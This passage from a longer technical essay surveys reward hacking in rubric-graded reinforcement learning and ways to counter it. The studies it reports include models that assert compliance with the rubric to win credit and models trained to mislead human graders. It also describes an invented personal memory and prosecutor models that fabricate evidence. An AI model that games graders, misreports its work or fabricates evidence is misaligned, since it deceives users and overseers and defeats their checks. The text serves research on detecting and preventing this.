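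Some trained models come closer to persuasion by assuring the grader that their answers meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an unplanned case of this, found while comparing two ways to prepare a model for rubric-based training. The first fine-tuned the model on answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view. The second had the model write its own answers and trained it, word by word, towards what the larger model would have written next.

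After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on scientific questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers from the model prepared with fixed examples and 1.7% of those from the other model. The flagged answers referred to the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. The same grader then marked the flagged answers again, with an added instruction not to give credit for bare claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since only flagged answers were graded again, they must have lost about 0.57 on average.

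One question asks for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The printed excerpt from the first model's answer describes a derivation without carrying it out, states that the answer is at least 7,000 words long, and ends, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer a perfect 1.000. The other model's answer, with the formulas written out, got 0.648.

Neither model had the rubric when it answered. The first one probably learned this way of talking from its examples, which the larger model had written to satisfy a rubric, and reinforcement learning then made it more common. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a grader with a warning in its instructions may be too harsh. The other model's score hardly moved (from 0.894 to 0.889), but this is only weakly reassuring because so few of its answers were graded a second time.

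Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found the same behavior in a policy trained with Rubric-ARM-8B, a grader that reads two answers and picks the better one. They tested the policy on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Of the policy's answers, 56 contained an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 of the untrained model's. Under strict checking, the policy followed every instruction on 63.4% of requests, down from 72.1% before training.

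A developer who relied on a language model's comparisons might have missed the decline. The same policy's score rose from 52.9 to 62.0 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. Most of the gain disappeared when the comparison controlled for style. Reading-only graders don't always have this effect. Liu and Wang also trained a policy with another such grader, Rubric-RM-8B, and found only one explicit claim of compliance.

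### A grader with a known weakness

In these two cases, nobody knows exactly what the grader was responding to. Wang and colleagues, who had pointed out how hard a grader's biases are to separate, got around the problem by adding one on purpose. In their test environment, called CHERRL, one grader marks the answer against the rubric and a second checks only for a chosen feature, such as explicit self-praise. The training reward is

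$$R_{\text{train}}=R_{\text{rubric}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second grader finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Because the environment records the two parts separately, the researchers could see when the policy began to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and dated the start of reward hacking to the step by which the training reward had diverged from the rubric score and self-praise had become common among the highest-scoring answers. This was step 478 on a set of instruction-following tasks and step 460 on HealthBench. On HealthBench, the model trained with the bonus ended with a score of 36.1, below the 42.8 it scored before any training. A model trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

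The late start matters in practice, since a developer who checked the policy at step 400 and found nothing wrong could easily have stopped looking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the timing depends on whether the rewarded feature tends to go with good answers. They measured this in the first 60 steps with an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)/(1-P(B\mid T))}{P(B\mid \text{not }T)/(1-P(B\mid \text{not }T))}$$

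Here $B$ means that an answer has the feature and $T$ means that it does the task well. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 on the instruction-following tasks and 0.57 on HealthBench. If 10% of the poor answers contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of the good ones did. Rewarding good answers therefore made self-praise slightly rarer at first, which worked against the bonus.

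A bonus for phrases of blessing had a ratio of about 1 on HealthBench, and the policy was exploiting it by step 68. The pattern is plausible but comes from only six runs. In two further runs, the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature.

The researchers added the bias themselves, so CHERRL can't show how common such biases are. Some graders do have weaknesses of this general kind. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), persuasive wording raised model graders' marks for wrong mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average.

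### Human graders and the appearance of correctness

The same problem exists with human graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently: answering questions about long passages and arguing for the answer, and writing short programs. They then asked people whether the models' answers were correct, which is a question about content, rather than how they felt about the text.

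For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see both the passage and the model's argument. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Each group judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

After training, the models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved them more often, by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points in the reading task and 14.3 points in programming. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose by 24.1 points in the reading task (from 41.0% to 65.1%, in the version trained on human judgments of similar answers) and by 18.3 points in programming.

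In that version of the reading task, the graders' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Graders reported that the trained model persuaded in ordinary ways, by cherry-picking or inventing supporting evidence and making consistent but untrue arguments.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. So the results apply to hurried graders, who had to rely on the model's account of the evidence. Such graders are fairly common, and a language model grading without the heater company's files has to rely on the account it is given in a similar way, however long it takes.

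### Programs, tools and restricted evidence

Better checking gives the grader evidence beyond the answer's own claims. For some criteria, a program can determine the whole result. Liu and Wang trained a grader that decides, criterion by criterion, whether to run code. In one of their examples, the response must contain the letter p at least 15 times. One response contains 16 and the other 13. Their grader counted with a program and preferred the response with 16 in all six attempts. Rubric-ARM-8B, which applied the same rule by reading alone, preferred the response with 13 every time.

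An answer can't change a program's count by claiming to have followed the instructions. When Liu and Wang trained policies with their grader, at most 2 of the 541 answers made such a claim, and the share of IFEval requests satisfied under strict checking rose from 72.1% to 76.0%. The grader's training also mattered. The grader identified the better answer in 83.3% of pairs built from IFEval, compared with 70.7% for the same small model using the same procedure before its special training. A tool seems to help mainly when the grader has learned to use it.

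A program can do part of the grading even for the many criteria that aren't simple counts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the grading of answers to questions about images into two steps. A language model extracts the relevant value, such as a time or a number, from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy that value into the record by mistake. It isn't shown the image either, because a grader that can work out the solution may give credit to an answer that never states it.

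For the heater letter, the language model would extract the stated fault rate, "fewer than 1 in 10,000". A program with access to the company's files would compare this with the 1 in 400 recorded there and give no credit. The reference to the engineers' confirmation would not affect the grade unless it somehow led the language model to extract the wrong number.

Yu and colleagues tested this arrangement on 1,000 faulty responses made for the purpose. The table shows how often the grader wrongly gave credit, in percent, for three of the four types of fault:

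| Set-up | No final answer given | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader also sees the image | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Grader also sees the correct value | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program, grader decides alone | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All four set-ups were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested graders only on those would see no reason to prefer the full method. Its advantage appears on the kind of text that training tends to produce once a policy has found a weakness in the grader. The advantage is fairly small, and even the full method gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the checks on responses written to fool it.

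Training with the whole system produced higher average scores on 15 image benchmarks than training on final answers alone. The averages were 77.7 versus 76.4, 78.1 versus 76.4, and 78.2 versus 77.4 on three sets of training data. The system also rewards intermediate steps, which the simpler method ignores, so these gains don't measure the effect of better checking alone.

Even when a criterion needs judgment throughout, the grader can be required to point to its evidence. In their final comparison, Wang, Shi and colleagues required the grader to quote the passage that met each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. A grader that has to quote a derivation will have trouble if the answer only says that there is one. But the quoted passage may still be false, so the requirement protects against missing content better than against wrong content.

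Automated graders can also check too little. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of its unit tests, which imitated how people check code, and used no human opinions in the reward. Persuasive writing can't get a broken program through a test, yet the trained model still learned to write wrong programs that people accepted. A deterministic check prevents the model from persuading the grader, but it doesn't close any gap between what the check tests and the property it is meant to measure.

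### Making mistakes harder to exploit

Strong graders cost more, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of grades. *Rubric Dropout* keeps an inexpensive grader, GPT-4o-mini, and tries to stop the policy from relying on any particular mistake the grader makes. At each training step, it randomly removes some of the criteria from the reward, typically 30% to 50%. It removes the same criteria for every answer to a given prompt, so the answers' scores remain comparable.

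To see why this might help, let $u$ be the amount by which an answer's weighted score exceeds the group's average, and let $\delta_k$ be the amount by which its mark on criterion $k$ exceeds the group's average mark. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the amount that remains, $\tilde{u}$, has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{Var}[\tilde{u}]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

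Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f=0.5$, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the variance of the lead is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. An answer that relies on one trick therefore gets a noisier signal than one that is better on several criteria. The researchers present this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

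In runs without dropout, the training grader's scores kept climbing, while a stronger grader's scores rose at first and then fell. On the science benchmark, ResearchQA, they fell about 22 points from their peak. Dropout slowed the decline. Late in training, the stronger grader's scores were up to 3 points higher with dropout than without it on HealthBench-Hard and up to 7 points higher on ResearchQA, although the best scores reached during training were about the same.

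Undeserved credit became less common but didn't go away. For the largest model, the share of criteria that the training grader accepted and the stronger one rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. The training grader rarely made the opposite mistake (at most 3.1% of the time), so nearly all its errors favoured the policy.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign for developers who can't afford stronger graders even as an occasional check. They show the policy the rubric, have it write some answers, and measure how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria, this likelihood should move closer to the likelihood with the rubric. In all four runs, the measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the stronger models' score and peaked within 100 steps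 of it. The weak grader's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it didn't show when to stop.

### An accurate grader and an incomplete list

Even an accurate grader checks only the criteria in its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader against those from the untrained model. Using the rubric, these models rated the trained model's answers higher on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without it, they rated the untrained model's answers higher on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

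A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and little went to errors or padding. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. But the evidence is correlational, and adding up points may also be a cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in medical consultations, where the trained model covered more of the rubric than the untrained one but gave less appropriate answers by physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. It proposes giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them, so that easy extras can't make up for missing a critical decision.

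This limits what a developer can expect from switching from effect criteria to content criteria and using a better grader. It isn't evidence about influence, though, because none of it involves persuading a grader.

### Why better checking can't repair an effect criterion

Better checking narrows the gap between the grader's verdict and the correct one. When a grader reports its own reaction, there is no such gap, so the rate of incorrect new credit would be meaningless.

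Asking the grader for a quotation wouldn't help either, because it could quote any of the five paragraphs of reassurance in the letter that buries the fault rate. A program could count reassuring phrases, but that would measure only the wording. Random dropout would make the signal for reassurance noisier without changing its average direction.

Restricting the evidence doesn't stop a false claim from earning points when the grader predicts an owner's reaction. Owners don't have the company's files, so the grader has to set aside the true fault rate and consider what the letter would lead them to believe. The record used to catch false claims under the content criterion therefore has no bearing on the reassurance score. If "fewer than 1 in 10,000" would calm owners, an accurate grader has to award the points for calm, even while a program takes away the points for the fault rate.

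## What rewording a criterion changes

A developer can reword an effect criterion that a better grader can't repair. The new wording may change what a policy has to write to earn the points, or only how the criterion sounds. The developer can tell which by looking at what makes the criterion true.

Earlier, $v_c(y,f,r)$ stood for the correct verdict on criterion $c$, given a text $y$, the facts $f$ and a reader $r$. Two wordings $c$ and $c'$ set the same target when

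$$v_c(y,f,r)=v_{c'}(y,f,r)\quad\text{for all } y, f, r$$

If the correct verdicts differ for even one text, the target has changed. Developers have at least five kinds of rewording to choose from:

| Rewording | Example | What makes the new wording true |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Convincing" becomes "compelling" | A reader's reaction, as before |
| Writer's aim | "The reader is reassured" becomes "the letter tries to reassure" | An attempt in the text |
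| Ban on a known trick | The rubric gains "does not open with praise" | The old condition, plus the absence of one feature |
| Named content | "The reader is reassured" becomes "gives the fault rate and its source" | Particular facts in the text |
| Idealised reader | "Convincing" becomes "would convince a careful expert" | Depends on what the expert knows and accepts |

### Synonyms

Changing a criterion from "the owner finds the letter convincing" to "the owner finds the letter compelling" leaves the correct verdicts and the target the same, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

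The grader may still react differently to the two words. Suppose it passes 12 of 16 letters as "convincing" but only 4 as "compelling", because the second word sounds more demanding. If this were the only criterion, GRPO would give each letter that passes an advantage of

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

where $p$ is the share of letters that pass. That comes to 0.58 for "convincing" and 1.73 for "compelling". If both words rank the letters in the same order, the stricter one pushes the policy three times as hard towards the letters that pass, and those are the four that moved the grader most. A synonym can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive, but it doesn't redirect it.

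Some apparent synonyms change what is being graded. Replacing "convincing" with "well supported" keeps only one of the two senses of "convincing", the one about adequate reasons.

### Scoring the attempt

"The letter tries to reassure the owner" describes an act, in Austin's sense, and not its result. The electrician and the anxious owner no longer affect the verdict, so this is a content criterion. A clumsy letter that alarms its readers by repeating "please don't worry" would still meet it, and the policy gets no extra reward for finding the phrases that best reassure owners.

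But the scores of the three heater letters don't change. Suppose the company replaces its two reaction items with "tries to reassure the reader that the heater is safe to use" (5 points) and "tries to show that the company acted responsibly" (3 points). The soothing letter and the burying letter meet both. The frank letter meets only the second, by offering a free replacement. The totals are still 7 for the frank letter, 8 for the soothing letter and 12 for the burying letter. The company now scores content instead of an effect, but the content it chose is comforting language.

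Another risk is that the grader still rewards a letter's effect on the reader, because it has only the text and may treat the letter's success as evidence that the writer tried. That would at least be a mistake, which a better grader could avoid.

### Banning a known trick

A ban leaves the original criterion in place and rules out one way of meeting it. Suppose the heater company notices that the soothing letter and the burying letter both begin by thanking the owner, and adds a criterion worth 2 points, "does not open with thanks or praise". The frank letter now scores 9 of 14, the soothing letter 8 and the burying letter 12. If the company instead gives zero to any letter that breaks the ban, only the frank letter scores above zero. But the policy can delete the opening thanks, and the burying letter then scores 12 of 12 again.

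Developers often ban a trick after seeing a model use it in training. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe doing this for a model called Rubicon. They examined answers that had earned unusually high rewards in early training runs and sorted the tricks into recurring patterns. They used these patterns to write a check, which they applied in all later stages. It gives zero to any answer that opens with praise for the user's question or includes praise for the answer itself, however good the rest is.

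The printed instructions for this check, which read like a prompt for a language model, are to isolate the first sentence and look for praise of the question. "This is a great question" breaks the ban, while "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't. A grader that followed the instructions literally would miss the same compliment in the second sentence.

Huang and colleagues report that the check prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures for this. They report that the finished model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, compared with 65.3 for the model they started from. That gain reflects the whole method, which includes more than 10,000 rubrics and two stages of training, so it doesn't isolate what the bans contributed.

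Elsewhere, their rubrics keep the effect wording. One criterion is whether an answer can forge "a meaningful intellectual and emotional connection with the user". Another, for plain storytelling, is whether it can "feel right". In one example, the prompt is "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model answers that it doesn't experience emotions or personal moments as people do. The model trained for the plain style describes the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as its own memory. In a Chinese example, the trained model writes in its reasoning that an AI has no real experiences, then answers with a story about a father who carried the narrator to school on his back.

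Neither ban covers an invented memory. The effect wording may not have produced the memory, since the same rubric also asks for concrete physical detail, and the researchers chose which examples to print. Still, a reader who wants a human connection might well prefer the trek to the disclaimer.

### Kimi K2's two bans

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes similar bans in a model with about a trillion parameters. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the model writes several answers and then, acting as critic, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Three core rubrics cover clarity, conversation and objectivity. Two prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop reward hacking, and staff wrote others for particular contexts.

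The first prescriptive item forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. The second forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, which would cover the answer quoted earlier that ended by announcing it met the rubric criteria. Kimi Team also added a separate layer to detect false claims of having followed instructions that a program or a model can check.

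One of the core items, "Conversational Fluency and Engagement", is defined mostly by features of the text. It requires coherence, relevant observations, sparing use of follow-up questions and an interest in the topic. A critic that follows this definition scores mostly content, though the name sounds like an effect criterion because "engagement" usually means that people keep using a product.

The published results don't isolate the effect of the bans. On 17 July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. It also won 85% of the creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard. Both results are based on which answers judges preferred, so they might not reveal a model that had found subtler ways to please.

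Kimi Team acknowledges that the rules may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, because they penalize hedges such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. The two bans as printed don't mention hedging, so either the full rules go further or the critic applies them broadly. A heater letter that admitted "we don't yet know whether other models have this fault" could be graded lower under such rules. The bans remove flattery but may encourage unwarranted confidence, which also influences the reader.

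Banning self-praise makes sense when the grader favors it. In the CHERRL environment, where a second grader pays a bonus for one chosen feature, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The same model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 when trained without the bonus. But bonuses for particular words and for a particular layout also lowered the score, each to 27.3, and a ban on self-praise would not have prevented those drops. A list of bans covers only the tricks people have already noticed, and the model keeps trying new ones as long as the criterion rewards a reaction.

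### The heater rubric, rewritten

The company can instead name the content it thinks should reassure an owner. In the new rubric, two items about facts replace the two reaction items and carry the same weights.

The letters need a little more detail to qualify. Suppose the frank letter now tells owners that they can use the heater again once they fit the new plug. It adds that the company found the fault on 2 March and stopped selling the heater on 4 March. The burying letter includes the same facts in its sixth paragraph. The soothing letter is unchanged.

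| Criterion | Weight | Frank letter | Soothing letter | Burying letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what makes the heater unsafe and when it may be used again | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Says what the company has done, with dates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives the fault rate correctly | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tells owners to unplug, and how to replace | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Without the added facts, the frank letter and the burying letter would each have earned only 4 points. The other 8 points now require information, and warmth can't earn them unless the grader makes a mistake. The soothing letter, which previously scored higher than the frank one, now scores zero.

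The company can also word a criterion so that the grader is less likely to make mistakes. "Gives the fault rate correctly" requires the grader to find out the rate, while "States that 1 in 400 plugs overheats" gives the grader the rate from the company's files. Asking for a source as well helps only if the criterion specifies which source counts, because the grader could otherwise accept "our engineers have confirmed" as a source.

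The letter that buries the warning still ties with the frank one, because nothing in the rubric concerns order. To separate them, the company adds a criterion worth 3 points: "The warning and the instruction to unplug are in the first three sentences." The frank letter now earns 15 of 15 points and the other earns 12. The new criterion concerns the text itself, and a program could come close to checking it.

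Training with the new criterion at first makes the burying letter more likely. In a GRPO group made up of these three letters, the frank letter gets a reward of 1.00, the soothing letter 0 and the burying letter 0.80. Their advantages are about +0.93, −1.39 and +0.46. The burying letter's advantage is positive because its reward is above the group's average. Training makes it less likely only once soothing letters have become rare. In a group with just the frank and burying letters, their advantages are +1 and −1.

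It also doesn't cover every way of playing down a fault. A letter could put the warning and the instruction first, then add five paragraphs suggesting that most owners have had no trouble and needn't hurry, and still earn 15 of 15. The company could add "does not suggest that the heater is safe to use before the owner replaces the plug", which is again about content, but each such addition deals only with a kind of letter that somebody has thought of.

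### Looking for the letter that passes and fails

Someone can go looking for such letters before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, built a procedure that does this with language models in several roles:

1. One drafts a rubric from the user's request.
2. An attacker writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and states what is wrong with it.
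3. A grader marks the answer. If it earns full marks, a judge that hasn't seen the rubric decides whether the stated defect is real and serious.
4. A repairer revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only that the answer names the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until a repair adds a check on the continent. For the heater rubric, the attacker would have to write the letter that buries the warning, and then the letter that warns first and soothes afterwards.

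Yang and colleagues tested rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model drafted in one go picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*. Writing out a deliberately flawed answer seems to matter. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed but had no deliberate defect. The rubrics barely grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria.

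On two of the three test suites, the relative gains were largest when the grader was GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because their repairer has to include in each criterion the facts needed to judge it, so the grader has to know less. This supports putting "1 in 400" into the heater criterion.

They then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were small. For one model, the rival method won slightly more often on raw preferences (39.99% to 39.64%) but lost when the comparison controlled for length (31.89% to 33.64%). Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce reward hacking.

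The procedure depends on its judge. If the judge finds nothing seriously wrong with a letter that puts a fire risk in the sixth paragraph, the attack doesn't count and the rubric doesn't change.

### The careful expert

Rewording a criterion to refer to an idealised reader is the hardest change to classify. If a developer changes "convincing" to "would convince a careful expert", the photograph of the founder no longer earns points, because no careful expert would accept it as evidence about a plug. The new criterion counts as content under the change-of-reader test, but its verb is still "convince", which describes an effect on a reader.

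Whether this wording removes the incentive to mislead depends on how much the expert knows. Suppose the two reaction items in the original heater rubric now give points for what would reassure and satisfy a careful expert. The soothing letter drops to zero because an expert would notice that it contains no facts, while the frank letter keeps its 7 points.

A fourth letter cites a test the company made up, in which an independent laboratory checked 10,000 plugs and found no fault. An expert who can't see the company's files might reasonably be reassured, so the letter earns 5 points for safety and 3 for responsibility. It gets none for the fault rate or the instructions, but its total of 8 is still higher than the frank letter's 7. If the imagined expert can see the files, the letter scores zero.

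Being careful doesn't protect the expert here, because the expert reasons well from a false report. The prosecutor experiment shows the same problem. Wei and colleagues told the prosecutor in its prompt that the judge was rational and would act only on the evidence received. After training, the prosecutor invented evidence for that judge, including the surveillance video. The description was in the prompt and not in the reward, so the experiment doesn't directly test an idealised criterion. But it does show that describing a reader as rational gives a model no reason to be truthful if the reader can't check.

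A writer can also influence a rational reader by choosing which true evidence exists, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does. To remove both kinds of influence, the developer has to imagine an expert who knows all the relevant facts and accepts only adequate reasons. A letter would then convince the expert exactly when it gives adequate reasons for a true conclusion, so the developer could remove the expert from the criterion without changing any verdict.

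The word "careful" causes a different problem, because careful people read to the end. An expert who reaches the sixth paragraph of the burying letter learns that the heater is dangerous, so the letter earns no points for safety, which is an improvement on the original rubric. But the expert would learn the same thing if the warning came first, so this criterion doesn't reward the policy for moving it up. The warning's position matters to the many owners who don't read carefully, and a standard based on a careful reader doesn't measure its effect on them.

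Experts also disagree, as the physicians did on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. If two fully informed experts can disagree and both be right, as they might about whether a letter's tone is comforting, the criterion is still about readers' reactions, but the readers are experts.

In training, the grader may still rely on its own impression of the letter, so the old target would remain despite the new wording. A developer can test for this by collecting fluent but unsupported letters and comparing the grader's marks with those of real experts. If the grader passes letters that the experts reject, the new wording has changed the grading less than it appears to.

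A criterion that asks for an idealised expert's verdict is still a reasonable backstop for faults that nobody has listed. An expert would object to a claim that Paris is in Asia whether or not the rubric mentions continents. For some tasks, no list captures the goal at all. Where a list is possible, the developer can ask what reasons the expert would give for accepting or rejecting the letter, and consider each reason as a possible content criterion.

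### Checkable items and mere checklists

Yang and colleagues recommend writing content criteria as yes-or-no items that each check one thing, contain the facts needed to judge them and don't overlap. Checking one thing at a time makes sense because Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders commonly give full credit for part of a compound requirement. The 5-point item in the rewritten heater rubric covers both what makes the heater unsafe and when it may be used again. Splitting it into items worth 3 and 2 points would make that grading error less likely.

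Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also want items that a grader can judge one at a time, but they warn against "a generic evaluation checklist". They look for criteria that still separate answers when all are broadly acceptable. An item that even superficial answers meet stops affecting the update. They also allow half marks.

Their other worry is that items judged separately can miss how the parts of an answer work together. The burying letter is a good example, since every fact in it passes and the fault lies in the arrangement. So Weng and colleagues add an overall mark for the whole answer. When a request has no constraints that code can check, the reward is

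$$R=\frac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_g$ is the overall mark on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much the overall mark counts.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the position criterion is removed from the rewritten rubric, so that the frank letter and the burying letter both have $s_r=1$. If the grader gives them overall marks of 0.9 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.95 and 0.75, and the frank letter wins, as it should. But if the grader likes the five warm paragraphs enough to give the burying letter 0.95, its reward is 0.975 and it wins. An overall mark can catch what the rubric missed, but it also lets the grader's impression back into the score. Weng and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ steadily during training, which should limit this effect.

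Training with the full reward raised Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1. The rubric, the overall mark and the code checks reportedly complement one another. In Gunjal and colleagues' best variant, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating, which also suggests that some overall judgment is useful.

A third view is that a rubric can be short and rough. The commentary *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* argues, without measurements, that a few tightly defined rules leave less room for reward hacking because they don't try to be comprehensive. Tight definitions probably help, but the claim that omitting things also helps is hard to reconcile with the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose accurately graded policy got worse overall on what its rubric barely covered.

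Yang and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence on the dispute. Two methods that turn a request into a checklist reached 71.0% and 73.0% accuracy, not far above the 70.1% for a rubric drafted in one step. The repaired rubrics kept the same yes-or-no form and gained 7 points. So the form of the items seems to matter less than whether anyone has checked that a bad answer fails them. This finding applies to picking the better of two answers, mostly on tasks such as mathematics, code and safety. It may not carry over to storytelling, where Huang and colleagues have the grader give marks from 1 to 5 and treat formulaic writing as a fault.

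### Comparing two wordings directly

None of the training experiments discussed so far compared effect wording with content wording on the same task while holding everything else fixed. So the prediction that the rewritten heater rubric would produce franker letters is based on the arithmetic of the scores and on experiments that also changed other things.

The closest result comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained copies of one model on different sets of rubrics. The copy trained only for creativity and empathy got worse at following instructions, losing 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, a test of constrained writing. The copy trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. The tasks changed along with the rubrics, so these losses can't be attributed to the wording.

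A direct test would train three copies of the same model with the same prompts and grader: one on the original heater rubric, one on the rewritten rubric, and one on the original with "comforted" in place of "reassured". The third copy would show how much the letters vary when only a synonym changes. People who had never seen the rubrics could then read the letters at their usual speed and say whether they would unplug the heater and how common they thought the fault was.

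## When the reader's reaction is the real goal

The heater company could rewrite its rubric because it knew what owners needed to know. For some texts, nobody can list the content that will produce the intended reaction. A joke can have a set-up, a pun and a surprise ending and still get no laugh. A condolence letter can name the dead man, recall something he did and avoid giving advice, and his widow may still find it cold. A lesson can explain every step correctly and leave the student unable to do the next problem. A public-health appeal can give the evidence for a vaccine and the clinic's address without getting anyone to come.

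### The case for keeping effect criteria

In these tasks, a list of required contents is only a guess about what will produce the effect. A model trained on that list can meet every item with a formulaic letter that comforts nobody. An effect criterion at least describes what the writer wants, and often the reader wants it too. Students take lessons to understand more, and people who ask for a joke hope to laugh. Even Wei and colleagues, whose prosecutors learned to invent evidence, mention useful kinds of persuasion, such as encouraging charitable giving and engagement with wellness programmes.

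Getting the reaction by bad means does more harm in some of these tasks than in others. How a joke gets its laugh hardly matters unless the joke is cruel, because a laugh can't turn out to be false the way a belief can. A condolence letter can comfort a widow with a memory of her husband that the model made up, but the comfort may not last once she finds out. An appeal can fill a clinic by exaggerating the danger of a disease, but people may trust the health service less next time. So a developer can probably grade a joke by whether the reader laughs, with few precautions, but needs many more to grade an appeal by whether the reader decides to get vaccinated.

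### Penalizing bad means

One precaution is to keep the effect in the reward and discourage the means the developer won't accept. Wei and colleagues tried several versions of this on their prosecutors. The mildest was to put definitions of all 42 persuasion strategies in the prompt, marked as acceptable or not. They also fine-tuned some prosecutors on 614 clean examples, meaning games in which their judge had found no misaligned strategy. The examples came either from the prosecutor model itself or from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how much each measure reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game before reinforcement learning began:

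| Preparation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean examples | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | 45.1% | 16.4% |

Once training rewarded belief shift alone, the models quickly went back to misaligned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. In some of their private reasoning, the models correctly listed the forbidden strategies, then used them anyway in the arguments that followed.

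Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the judge found:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's first and last beliefs, $r_f$ is the small formatting bonus, and $x_k$ is 1 if misaligned strategy $k$ appears anywhere in the game. After 200 steps, the penalty cut misaligned strategies by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. It cut them by 72.1% and 60.5% for models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples. The models' own examples added little once the penalty was in place.

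The penalty is large, since the stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and three misaligned strategies would cancel the gain from even a complete conversion. But it applies only once per strategy in each game, so after one fabricated claim has lowered the prosecutor's score by 0.3, five more don't lower it further. This may be one reason the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, the category that includes fabrication, though Wei and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

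The penalized models also persuaded less. Training on belief shift alone had raised belief shift by about 76% (4B) and 132% (8B). With the penalty, it rose by 27.3% and 26.0%, or by 31.0% and 48.5% with GPT-5.4-mini's examples. Part of that difference isn't a loss, because some of the extra persuasion came from made-up evidence.

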